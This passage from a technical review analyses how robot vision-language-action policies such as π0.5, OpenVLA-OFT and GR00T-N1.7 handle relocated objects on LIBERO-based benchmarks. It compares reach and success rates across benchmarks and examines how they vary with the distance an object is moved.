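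A layout task can add distractors to the original task or change the requested object's starting pose, and some tasks may do both. The distractors are drawn from a set of 416 objects that the policy never saw in LIBERO. The pose change randomly alters the requested object's position, height and orientation.

The change of pose has to preserve any relation that identifies the object, so if the instruction asks for the bowl next to the cookie box, the bowl has to stay next to the cookie box. The paper gives no range for how far the requested object moves, although it gives ranges for several other kinds of change, such as placing the camera between 1.01 and 2 times as far away.

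The table shows success rates in percent for all ten models. OFT-w is OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera, and OFT-m is OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together. NORA, WorldVLA and RIPT-VLA are other VLAs, and RIPT-VLA is built on OpenVLA-OFT.

| Model | Standard test | Layout, all candidates | Layout, final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 74.2 |
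| OFT-w | 95.3 | 72.3 | 69.9 |
| OFT-m | 97.6 | 73.2 | 68.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 31.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 76.5 | 74.2 |

Seven of the ten models lose 15 to 25 points on the candidate tasks. WorldVLA loses 39.7 points, OpenVLA 44.9 and UniVLA 60.9. The filtering removed easy tasks and lowered every model's score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, so it can't explain why LIBERO-Plus reports milder failures than LIBERO-PRO.

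Fei and colleagues also sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty. They ran OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA on every task and assigned levels by how many of the four succeeded, from Level 1, where all did, to Level 5, where none did. The levels therefore measure how many models failed, not how far an object moved. An object in a Level 5 layout task may have moved a long way, or only slightly but to an awkward angle.

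### The evidence for positional bias

Fei and colleagues scored the two parts of the layout change, distractors and changed poses, separately to see which lowered success more. Distractors alone lowered success only marginally for π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, while moving the requested object lowered it much more. They conclude that the models can ignore distracting objects but have a "positional bias", relying on memorised positions rather than on recognising the object.

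The first half of that conclusion needs some care. An arm that always heads for the object's training location will also pass most distractors by, so distractors should cause only a small loss whether the policy looks for the object or recalls where it was.

The second half is plausible, and the tests that recorded where the arm went support it for several of these models. But the LIBERO-Plus results alone are weaker evidence, because they are only success rates, and some of them dropped sharply in ways that memorised positions can't easily explain. π0's success fell to 6.6% when only the robot's starting pose changed, and to 15.8% when only the camera viewpoint changed. The objects were still in their training places in both tests, so an arm that went to the usual place would have found the right object there.

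A changed pose can also cause a failure after the arm has reached the right object, because the object may be turned or tilted so that the usual grasp no longer fits. In some of Fei and colleagues' examples of layout failures, the policy mistakes a nearby object for the plate. In another, the arm collides with a distractor, and in another, the policy fails to locate an object that has moved.

Zhang and colleagues later ran six policies once on each of the 1,525 layout tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT reached the requested object, meaning the gripper first closed on it or at least nearer to it than to anything else, in 87.7% of episodes, and completed the task in 72.6%. So in at least 15.1% of episodes it reached the object and still failed. Such episodes make up at least 55% of the failures for each of the six policies.

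That qualification matters for short moves, because closing the gripper at the object's training location can then count as a reach. In some of these failures, the policy could therefore have been reaching for the training location. The layout results are consistent with positional bias, but they don't show how often it causes a failure.

### The same policies on both tests

Zhang and colleagues report results for the same policies on both benchmarks, using the same measure. In the table, "Position" is LIBERO-PRO's swap on the Object suite, and "Layout" covers all four suites of LIBERO-Plus.

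| Policy | Reach rate, Position (Object) | Reach rate, Layout | Task success, Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2% | 87.7% | 72.6% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 88.5% | 60.0% |
| TurboVLA | 0.8% | 88.1% | 73.2% |
| π0-FAST | 0.0% | 91.1% | 74.3% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 90.4% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 22.0% | 94.5% | 85.8% |

π0.5 reached the requested object in 94.5% of layout episodes but in only 22.0% of episodes with swapped Object items. The contrast is even starker for the other five policies, which almost never reached a swapped item and yet reached the requested object in about nine of ten layout episodes.

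The Layout column includes three suites that the Position column leaves out, but that difference doesn't explain the gap. On the Object suite alone, Fei and colleagues measured layout success of 71.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and 84.5% for π0-FAST. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.6% and 0.0% after the swaps on that suite.

SmolVLA has hardly any ability to find an object that is clearly away from its training location, yet its reach rate on the layout test was 88.5%. That result is a useful baseline because it shows that a policy can evidently score that high without this ability. π0.5 scored only six points higher.

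### Why the layout test is easier

LIBERO-Plus reports milder failures partly because it averages tasks that move the requested object with tasks that only add distractors. Adding distractors leaves the object in its training location, so a policy that recalls that location will still reach the object unless a distractor gets in the way or confuses the policy. The average therefore hides how the policy does when the object has moved.

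The moves also seem to be mostly short, judging by a rough estimate of how often π0 succeeded when an object was moved. Suppose UniVLA, one of the models that lost little to distractors, still completed 85% of the tasks with distractors alone, ten points below its standard score. Since its overall layout score was 34.3%, those tasks can make up at most 40% of the test, and at least 60% must have involved a moved object. π0 scored 70.4% overall, so even if it completed every task with distractors alone, it must have completed at least half of the tasks with a moved object.

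Yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0 never reached a swapped Object item, and all of those items had moved at least 17.9 cm. It also never reached a Goal object that had moved more than 20 cm to an empty place. If π0 completed half of the layout tasks with a moved object, many of those objects had probably moved much less. The estimate of half assumes that a "marginal" loss is ten points, but a loss of twenty would still put π0 at about 45%.

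A policy can handle a small shift in an object's position more easily because the arm can head for the training location as usual, then use local tracking to correct the last few centimetres. This would explain how π0.5 handled most of Chen and colleagues' 10 cm shifts.

Not every policy can make this correction. OpenVLA failed even 7 cm from a trained slot in the trials of Pang and colleagues, and its layout score is the lowest in the first table. Its lack of a wrist camera may not explain this. OpenVLA-OFT scores 72.3% on the candidate layout tasks without a wrist camera and 77.1% with one, so the main camera alone seems to be enough for many of them.

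The rule about relations restricts the moves most in the Spatial suite, where the instruction identifies the bowl by its surroundings. It hardly matters in the Object suite, because an instruction such as "pick up the butter" mentions no neighbouring object. Filtering and balancing removed 188 of 500 candidates from the Spatial suite, the most of any suite, and 75 from the Object suite. Nine of the ten models had their best layout score on the Spatial suite, including OpenVLA-OFT at 93.9% and π0-FAST at 95.5%.

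The swap in LIBERO-PRO has none of these features. On the Object suite, there is another item to grasp at the old location, and the requested item is usually too far away for the arm to correct toward it.

LIBERO-Plus is the milder benchmark only for changes in object position. OpenVLA scores 15.6% across all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. It scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO, even though, as Singh and Kanjilal point out, it solved none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. The LIBERO-PRO total is higher because it includes tests of changed appearance and wording, in which the usual movements still work. Neither benchmark's overall score is a good measure of how a policy handles moved objects.

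### What a high layout score establishes

By November 2026 the best layout scores were around 86%. Zhang and colleagues measured 85.8% for π0.5 and 85.4% for RSS, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned by another group. Small differences between studies mean little, because the same policy can score quite differently when different groups test it. On the final benchmark, Fei and colleagues measured 68.9% for π0, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.9%.

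RSS also shows that policies with similar layout scores can differ greatly in how often they reach relocated objects. After LIBERO-PRO's swaps, RSS reached 78.8% of the Object items, compared with 22.0% for the standard π0.5. On the layout test, the two had almost the same success rate, and their reach rates were 96.2% and 94.5%.

Developers can also raise the layout score without training a policy on moved targets. Fei and colleagues trained OFT-m further on a larger dataset whose layout examples added distractors but left the target poses unchanged, and its score rose from 68.7% to 77.6%.

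A high layout score shows that a policy can cope with unfamiliar objects on the table and at least some changes in the requested object's position and orientation, which the standard test can't show. A robot in a kitchen or a warehouse will meet such changes constantly. A low score can reveal a weakness that the standard test misses. UniVLA fell from 95.2% on the standard test to 34.3% after layout changes that lowered other policies' scores by about 20 points.

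To assess how policies handle relocated objects, researchers would need the score on the tasks that move the target and the distance of each move. Published comparisons usually give less. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026), for example, breaks down its LIBERO-Plus results by suite and by kind of change, but its single layout column combines tasks that move the target with tasks that only add distractors.

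## How common the behaviour is across models and tasks

Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO usually reach for the requested object's training location after it has swapped places with another object. Zhang and colleagues recorded where six such policies first closed the gripper in five Object tasks (alphabet soup, BBQ sauce, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice). Five of the policies closed it at the training location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the requested item. The sixth, π0.5, closed it there in 121 of 200.

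| Policy | Episodes | Training place | Requested item | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 1 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 37 |

π0.5's gripper closed on the requested item 42 times by the looser count and 28 times by the conservative one. Another 37 closes were neither on the requested item nor in either training slot, so nearly a fifth of the model's episodes failed in some other way.

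When Zhang and colleagues repeated the π0.5 test with all 50 start states of each task, the gripper first closed at the training location in 154 of 250 episodes (62%), compared with 61% in the first run.

The choice of tasks hardly matters for the other five policies. Over all ten Object tasks, each policy first closed the gripper at the training place in 466 to 496 of 500 episodes. Together they reached the requested item in five of the 2,500 episodes. TurboVLA reached the tomato sauce four times, and OpenVLA-OFT reached the cream cheese once. Both items stood in the other training slot, so the conservative count excludes these five cases and is zero. The larger run used a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, while the first run used one trained only on the Object suite, but the wider training made almost no difference to where the arm went.

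### Differences between objects and suites

π0.5's reach rate of 22.0% over the ten Object tasks is an average of very uneven results. It reached the cream cheese in every episode, the butter in 50%, the alphabet soup in 42% and the orange juice in 28%. It never reached any of the other six items in 300 episodes. Someone who tested π0.5 only with milk and ketchup would conclude that it can't find moved objects at all, and someone who tested only cream cheese would conclude the opposite.

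π0.5 did much better on the Goal suite, with a reach rate of 75.8% after LIBERO-PRO's swaps. As on Spatial, though, some targets probably stayed where they were, so the five tasks below are more informative. SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT never reached the target in any of them, although they do so routinely when nothing has moved, so the target had probably changed places. The figures are percentages of 50 episodes.

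| Goal task | OpenVLA-OFT | SmolVLA | TurboVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 0 | 0 | 18 | 58 | 0 | 100 |
| Wine bottle on the rack | 0 | 0 | 22 | 40 | 4 | 100 |
| Turn on the stove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Push the plate to the stove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 60 |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

π0.5 clearly differs from the other five here. It went to the wine bottle every time and to the stove almost every time, so it can't be choosing its destination only from memory. π0-FAST also found the bottle in about half of its episodes, although it never reached a swapped item in the Object suite.

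An object's name alone does not determine whether a policy reaches it. π0.5 reached the cream cheese in all 50 Object episodes but in none of the 50 Goal episodes. The Goal task is feasible, since RSS, another group's fine-tuned version of π0.5, reached the cream cheese in 58% of the same episodes. In the Object suite, the cream cheese was in the other training slot, which may explain π0.5's perfect score.

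### The 381 labelled rollouts

Chen and colleagues classified videos of π0.5 in 381 test episodes, or rollouts, which they built by applying a set of rules to tasks from all four suites. π0.5 carried out the original task, or nearly did, in 200 rollouts, switched to another demonstrated task in 59, and joined parts of several in 5. These three outcomes form the "retrieval-like" group, which makes up 69% of the total. π0.5 carried out the changed task, at least approximately, in 101 rollouts (27%), and its movement had no recognisable structure in 16 (4%).

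These labels depend on judgement, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the rollouts. The two annotators agreed on whether the behaviour was retrieval-like in 90.6% of these rollouts, and on which of seven finer labels applied in 73.5%. For the retrieval-like label, Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. Chen and colleagues also ran an automatic check on 99 Goal rollouts in which the annotator had recognised a demonstrated task. In 87 of them, the most similar demonstration came from the task the annotator had named.

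The same 381 tests on GR00T-N1.7 gave a similar overall share of familiar behaviour, 73%. The table gives percentages of rollouts.

| Suite | Rollouts | π0.5: familiar behaviour | π0.5: changed task | GR00T-N1.7: familiar behaviour | GR00T-N1.7: changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 120 | 51.7 | 42.5 | 54.2 | 33.3 |
| Object | 69 | 58.0 | 40.6 | 84.1 | 15.9 |
| Goal | 120 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 71.7 | 0.8 |
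| Long | 72 | 87.5 | 9.7 | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| All | 381 | 69.3 | 26.5 | 73.2 | 13.6 |

In the remaining rollouts, the robot makes no coherent movement. These rollouts are rare except for GR00T-N1.7 on the Goal suite, where they make up 27.5%.

In 312 of the 381 rollouts the instruction changed, for example to name a different object or destination, and some of those tests moved no object, so neither figure measures how often policies reach for the training location. The overall share also depends on the mix of tests. Under two of the rules, the 10 cm shift and a rewording of where the bowl stands, the familiar behaviour can still be correct. Without them, 87% of the remaining 291 π0.5 rollouts were retrieval-like.

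Only 39 rollouts had the requested item swapped with another while the instruction stayed the same. π0.5 stuck to the original behaviour in 34 of them, which broadly agrees with the first gripper closures that Zhang and colleagues recorded. Chen and colleagues don't break down GR00T-N1.7's results in the same way, but it carried out the changed task in only 11 of the 69 Object rollouts, so it followed at most 11 of the 30 shifts of 10 cm, compared with 25 for π0.5. GR00T-N1.7 seems to adjust less well even to short moves.

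### Four evaluations of π0.5 after a position swap

Four groups have published π0.5's success rate under LIBERO-PRO's position test. The fourth group, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*Ground, Guide, Act*, 2026), ran the official π0.5 for 8,000 episodes across four kinds of change. It completed 92.0% of tasks with a paraphrased instruction, 80.2% with altered objects and 22.2% after position swaps.

| Evaluation | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean without Long |
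|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 20 | 17 | 38 | 8 | 25.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 46.6 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 9.4 | 33.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 45.2 | 16.6 | 33.2 | not run | 31.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues | – | – | – | 2.4 | 28.8 |

The last figure follows from the average of 22.2% over four suites and the 2.4% on Long.

The headline averages range from 21% to 32%, partly because the groups tested different suites. Zhang and colleagues left out Long, the hardest suite, in which a wrong destination in either part of a task causes it to fail. On the three suites that all four groups tested, the averages range from 25% to 33%.

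Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the Spatial suite. The swap there probably moved the plate more often than the bowl, so the disagreement is weak evidence about whether policies reach for an object's training location. On the Object suite, the three published scores are within two points of each other.

The close match on the Object suite is partly luck, however, because the two evaluations differ on which items π0.5 can fetch. With the alphabet soup, for example, Zhang and colleagues measured 38% success and Zhou and colleagues measured zero. Random variation within an evaluation is too small to explain this difference. When Zhang and colleagues repeated all 500 Object episodes with a different random seed for generating actions, success went from 16.6% to 17.2%.

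How a model is fine-tuned can greatly affect its success on tasks where objects have been moved. Chen and colleagues trained their own versions of π0.5 on the original LIBERO demonstrations, without any examples of moved objects. When they kept the language model's weights fixed and trained the rest, success on swapped Object tasks averaged 38.3% over three training runs, about twice the official version's 18.2%. A similar run with half as many examples per training step reached 23.8%. They also fine-tuned a version on the Object suite alone with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. That version completed 94.2% of the standard Object tasks and none of the swapped ones.

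All of these policies are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, π0.5. A swap score for one version is weak evidence about what another would do, even if both score equally well on the standard test.

Task success rates also understate how often π0.5 picks up the right object. Zheng and colleagues studied 390 position-test episodes stage by stage and found that it lifted the target in 42.3% of them, though some of those targets may not have been moved.

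### GR00T-N1.7 and the effect of a newer release

GR00T-N1.7 is a later model than π0.5 and handles the standard LIBERO tasks well, but swaps defeat it almost completely. Chen and colleagues measured these success rates with NVIDIA's official checkpoints:

| Suite | Standard test | Position swap |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 93.6% | 1.2% |
| Object | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Goal | 94.2% | 2.2% |
| Long | 89.0% | 0.2% |

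A newer release therefore does not fix the problem by itself. The labelled rollouts suggest that these zero scores come mostly from familiar movements rather than a general breakdown, at least on the Object suite, where all 69 of GR00T-N1.7's rollouts contained a coherent movement.

Part of the gap between GR00T-N1.7 and π0.5 may come from how narrowly each was fine-tuned, so the gap alone doesn't show that GR00T-N1.7 is the worse model. GR00T-N1.7 has a separate official checkpoint for each suite, while the official π0.5 was trained on all four suites together. The π0.5 version that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the Object suite alone also scored zero after swaps.

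### Moved objects in LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026), the successor to LIBERO-PRO, tests a wider range of models. It applies 42 kinds of change to LIBERO tasks and compares 17 policies on eight of those tasks, two from each suite. One change gives the target object a different pose before the episode starts. The table shows success rates in percent for 11 of the policies, with the average on the unchanged tasks in the second column. X-VLA and MolmoAct2 are VLAs. Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will develop.

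| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Spatial, moved | Object, moved | Goal, moved | Long, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 | 73.3 | 36.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 73.3 | 41.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 76.7 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 |
| π0-FAST | 80.4 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 55.0 | 3.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 90.4 | 85.0 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 15.0 |
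| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 73.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| X-VLA | 95.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| UniVLA | 92.1 | 18.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 36.7 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All 17 policies, including the world-action models, did worse on average when the object's pose changed. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 completed nearly three quarters of the tasks with changed poses, while OpenVLA and π0 completed fewer than a tenth. π0's low score is partly due to a problem with this evaluation, in which it completed only 63.8% of the unchanged tasks, compared with more than 90% in most other evaluations.

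The Object scores are much higher than those after LIBERO-PRO's swaps. π0.5 completed 88.3% of these episodes and about 17% of the swapped ones, while π0-FAST completed 56.7% of these and none of the swapped ones. This change is evidently milder, probably because the objects move less far and don't swap places with other items. The choice of tasks may also matter. With two tasks per suite, a policy that solves one completely and fails the other scores 50%, and π0.5's results on swapped Object items vary just as much between tasks.

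These scores count completed tasks, so they can't show how often the arm went to the training location. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes models that still move toward the familiar location of an absent target, but presents this as a qualitative observation, not as proof of memorisation. The benchmark therefore supports the narrower conclusion that trouble with moved objects extends well beyond the six policies whose destinations Zhang and colleagues recorded.

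It also tests OpenVLA-OFT with and without the extra LIBERO-Plus training data from Fei and colleagues. The layout examples in that data never moved the requested object, and training on it did not help here. Success with moved objects averaged 45.0% across the four suites with the extra data and 47.1% without it.

In another of the benchmark's tests, the object moves after the episode has begun. π0.5's average success was 50.4%, down from 73.3% when the object was moved beforehand, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 36.2% to 5.4%. An arm that misses in this test may be reaching for the training location or for where the object was a moment earlier. In either case, the results show that new images received during the reach are often not enough to change the arm's destination.

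### Physical robots and policies with broader training

Nearly all of these figures come from policies fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow demonstrations and controlling a single simulated arm, a limit that Zhang and colleagues note for their own results. The swap is also a harder test than a short move. The count of 796 out of 800 therefore does not estimate how often a deployed robot would make this mistake, which would depend on how varied its training was and how far people moved things.

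The evidence from physical robots is consistent with this but limited. On a real UR5e arm, a version of π0.5 that Chen and colleagues had trained on a single arrangement of objects completed only 3 of 40 trials with the objects in new positions. Zheng and colleagues tested π0.5 on 11 glassware tasks with a Franka arm and a dexterous hand, and in some trials the target was in a position that never appeared in the demonstrations. Success rose by 30.9 percentage points when another model located the targets and a controller steered the arm toward them, so π0.5 alone must have failed often. However, these success rates don't show whether the arms went to the old positions or reached the right object and fumbled the grasp.

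Zheng and colleagues also tested π0 on a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one hand to the other. The same kind of help raised its success rate by 74.0 percentage points across altered versions of the task, so π0 succeeded at most 26% of the time without it. This extends the evidence to a different robot, but the alterations included changes to wording, appearance and goal as well as position.

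There is hardly any evidence about this behaviour in policies without narrow fine-tuning. VLATest covered seven such policies, but their training did not keep each object in one place, so they had no single location to return to. Zhang and colleagues recorded where policies reached, but only for policies fine-tuned on LIBERO.

Chen and colleagues report one result from an intermediate case, the simulated benchmark CALVIN, whose training scenes show the same drawer, slider and switch in three different arrangements. π0.5, fine-tuned on those scenes, completed the first instruction in 89.2% of 1,000 test sequences set in a fourth scene. No instruction was tied to a single location in training, so the high failure rates on LIBERO may not apply to policies trained on demonstrations with varied object positions.

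## How reaching changes with the distance an object is moved

π0.5 followed most shifts of 10 cm but reached few of the swapped Object items, all of which had moved at least 17.9 cm. That suggests a limit somewhere in between. Finding it is harder than it sounds, because a longer move usually also puts the object in a different part of the scene, and the tests at different distances often use different objects.

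### The displacement curve in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues plot task success against the distance an object has moved. Success drops to zero beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0. π0.5 still succeeds some of the time up to about 0.4 units, then also drops to zero.

The paper doesn't define the unit of distance. It calls what moved only "the manipulated object" and doesn't name the task. The simulator measures length in metres, so the distances are most likely 20 cm and 40 cm. The benchmark's released files don't quite fit this, because their test that shifts a single item moves it at most 35 cm. Either the curve comes from other files or the unit isn't metres.

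Some of the zero success rates may also be unavoidable. Singh and Kanjilal found that a 35 cm shift can put an item beyond the arm's reach, and π0.5's curve ends at roughly that distance if its unit is the metre. Zhou and colleagues write that the arm still headed for the original location after even small offsets, but they give no counts, and the curve shows only success rates, not where the arm went.

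### Three objects at six new places

In their LIBERO-Goal test, Zhang and colleagues moved the cream cheese, the bowl and the wine bottle to the same six new places, leaving the training location empty. The moves were under 20 cm in 40 episodes, 20 to 30 cm in another 40, and longer in 100. When the objects were at their training locations, all six policies reached them in every episode. The table shows the reach rates after the moves.

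| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 2.5% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The three π policies reach the object less often the farther it is moved. The other three almost never reach it even after the shortest moves, so the farthest move they can handle must be less than 20 cm.

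These rates measure how often the policy reached the object. It did not necessarily reach for the training location in the remaining episodes, and Zhang and colleagues don't report where the gripper closed in them. The training location is the most likely destination, as it was after swaps, but an unfamiliar gap in the scene could make other errors more common.

Reach rates also differ widely between objects, which the averages don't show. When the wine bottle was 15.1 cm from its training place, π0 reached it in nine of ten episodes and π0-FAST in two. When the cream cheese was 18.8 cm from its training place, π0 never reached it and π0-FAST always did. The next table gives π0.5's reach rate for each object at each new place, labeled by letter, with the distance moved.

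| Place | Cream cheese | Bowl | Wine bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.9 cm: 100% | 26.5 cm: 100% | 35.3 cm: 70% |
| B | 14.5 cm: 100% | 23.7 cm: 100% | 35.0 cm: 40% |
| C | 18.8 cm: 100% | 31.1 cm: 60% | 41.5 cm: 70% |
| D | 26.9 cm: 0% | 22.5 cm: 20% | 15.1 cm: 100% |
| E | 33.9 cm: 0% | 42.8 cm: 0% | 41.5 cm: 0% |
| F | 42.0 cm: 0% | 47.5 cm: 0% | 45.3 cm: 0% |

Most of the cells are either 0% or 100%. The 55% for the middle band is the average of 100%, 100%, 20% and 0% at four places, so its 40 episodes give little more information than one episode at each place would, and a different choice of places could have changed the average a lot.

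Distance can't be the only influence on whether a policy reaches a moved object. Positions C and E are both 41.5 cm from the wine bottle's training location, but π0.5 reached the bottle in seven of ten episodes at C and in none at E. It reached the bowl in every episode when the bowl was moved 26.5 cm, but in only two of ten when it was moved 22.5 cm. Across all three objects, π0.5 reached the object in 74 of 90 episodes at positions A, B and C, and in none of 60 at E and F.

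RSS, another group's version of π0.5, reached the bowl in all ten episodes at E and in seven at F, so these positions are not simply out of range. They may still be awkward for the standard π0.5, for example because the arm rarely moved in their direction during the demonstrations.

The results at place D are still evidence that distance matters. At A, B and C, the cream cheese had moved the least of the three objects, and π0.5 always reached it. At D, the bottle had moved the least and the cream cheese the most, and π0.5 always reached the bottle and never the cream cheese. Neither the place nor the object alone explains this, because an awkward place would affect all three objects and an object that is hard to recognise would be hard to find everywhere.

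### Why task success rises before it falls

π0.5 completed 47.5% of the tasks after moves under 20 cm, 57.5% after moves of 20 to 30 cm and 6% after longer ones. The rise in the middle doesn't mean that medium moves are easier. The mix of objects changes from band to band: three of the four scenes under 20 cm involve the cream cheese and none involves the bowl, while three of the four in the middle band involve the bowl.

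Of the objects it reaches, π0.5 handles the bowl best. All 23 successes in the middle band and all six beyond 30 cm were with the bowl. With the cream cheese at B and C, π0.5 was counted as reaching the object in all 20 episodes but never completed the task. The task was possible there, since a separately trained policy in the same comparison completed it in 11 of the 20. Some of the reaches counted at B may have been the gripper closing at the empty training location, since the cream cheese was only 14.5 cm from it.

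The 6% success rate for long moves has a different problem, which is that the task may be impossible in some of the scenes. Zhang and colleagues compared ten methods, including several designed to correct this behaviour, and none ever completed the task with the wine bottle at B, C, E or F, or with the cream cheese at F. These are half of the scenes in that band. π0.5 reached the bottle in 11 of 20 episodes at B and C, so in those episodes something must have gone wrong after the reach. The reach rates are therefore a much better guide to the effect of distance than these success rates.

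The same problem affects the curve from Zhou and colleagues, which measures only success. Their limits do roughly agree with the Goal results if the unit is a metre: π0 completed 10% of the tasks under 20 cm and none beyond, and π0.5 last succeeded at 31.1 cm. A somewhat smaller unit would fit about as well.

### Ten objects on a shared grid

A second test better separates the effect of distance from the effect of place. Zhang and colleagues put each of the ten requested items in LIBERO-Object at its training place and at six new places, and ran ten episodes per item at each place. They excluded starts where the item had settled against another object or more than 3 cm from its intended position. π0.5 reached the item in all 100 episodes at the training places. It reached the item in 179 of 200 episodes after moves of under 20 cm, in 16 of 143 after moves of 20 to 30 cm, and in none of 246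 after longer moves.

The test is informative because the suite has two training slots. The alphabet soup, ketchup, butter, milk and chocolate pudding share one slot, and the cream cheese, salad dressing, BBQ sauce, tomato sauce and orange juice share the other. All ten items were moved to the same six new places, so a place close to one group's training slot was far from the other group's.

| New places | Soup group: distance moved | Soup group: reached | Cream cheese group: distance moved | Cream cheese group: reached |
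|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three places | 11–17 cm | 143 of 150 | 27–39 cm | 7 of 150 |
| One place | 33 cm | 0 of 50 | 11–12 cm | 36 of 50 |
| Two places | 42–47 cm | 0 of 96 | 25–27 cm | 9 of 93 |

At the first three places, π0.5 reached nearly every item of the soup group and almost none of the other group. At the fourth place, the result was reversed. The arm can therefore travel to all four places and close the gripper there, so its range doesn't explain the failures. The outcome depends on how the place relates to the training slot of the item named in the instruction. It is hard to think of a property of the objects themselves, such as size or colour, that would make each group easy to find on a different side of the scene.

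This is the strongest evidence that distance from the training place has an effect of its own, but it covers only π0.5 and is weaker evidence of where the limit lies. No item was moved by between 17 and 25 cm, so the drop could occur anywhere in that range. The limit also differs between the two suites. In the middle band, π0.5 reached 55% of the Goal targets and 11% of the Object targets.

Fifteen of the 16 reaches in the middle band came from two items, the tomato sauce (eight) and the cream cheese (seven). Six of the cream cheese reaches happened at a place only 13 cm from the suite's other training slot. It seems unlikely that the arm headed for that slot and then found the cream cheese nearby, because π0.5 never reached any item of this group at the two neighbouring places, which are 11 and 17 cm from the same slot.

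Reaching an object on this grid often didn't lead to success either. When objects were moved less than 20 cm, π0.5 completed 105 of 200 episodes. With the milk and the ketchup about 13 cm from their training locations, it was credited with reaching them in all 20 episodes but never put them in the basket. A fumbled grasp would explain this, and so would the generous rule for crediting the nearest object. Still, an arm that always closed its gripper at the old location would have completed far fewer than 105 episodes.

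### When another object takes the old place

A swap in LIBERO-PRO puts another item at the object's training location, which these tests leave empty. If that item attracts the gripper or makes the scene look more familiar, a swap would be harder than moving the object the same distance to an empty spot.

The alphabet soup results give some support for this. In the swap, the soup moved 17.9 cm and butter took its place, and π0.5 reached the soup in 42% of 50 episodes. On the grid, where the soup apparently moved without a swap, π0.5 reached it in nine of ten episodes at about 17 cm. The orange juice results are evidence against it. π0.5 reached the juice in 28% of episodes after a swap moved it 25.6 cm, but in only one of 30 episodes at 25 to 27 cm on the grid. Each object's new place in the swap differed from its new places on the grid, so direction could explain either result. A proper test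 would repeat one move with the old place first occupied and then empty.

The difference is larger for π0, which never reached a swapped Object item but reached 17 of the 40 Goal targets that moved less than 20 cm to an empty place. Only one of the ten swaps is that short, so distance could still explain most of the difference.

### How far a blind movement could get

If a grasp aimed at the training location could still pick up an object moved 15 cm away, success at that distance would not show that a policy had adjusted its reach. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues measured how much error a grasp tolerates. Their hand-written controller for two LIBERO-Object tasks grasps at the coordinates it is given, without using images. They shifted those coordinates in a random direction while leaving the object in place.

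| Shift of the grasp | BBQ sauce | Alphabet soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 1 cm | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 2 cm | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 cm | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 8 cm | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Once the object was moved 4 cm, the blind grasp always failed. In a second experiment, Allada and colleagues gave the controller only the soup's average position. It completed 25 of 30 episodes with LIBERO's published start states, where the soup is always at the same point, as the target is in six of the suite's ten tasks. When they scattered the soup over the 5 by 5 cm square that the task definition allows, the controller completed 10 of 30. Given the soup's true position, it completed all 30, so the scattered positions were not harder in themselves.

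A learned policy may grasp differently and tolerate more or less error than this controller, but a few centimetres is a sensible estimate of how far an object can be moved before a purely memorised movement misses it. So when π0.5 completes a task after the object is moved 11 to 17 cm, it must be using its cameras to change where the arm goes.

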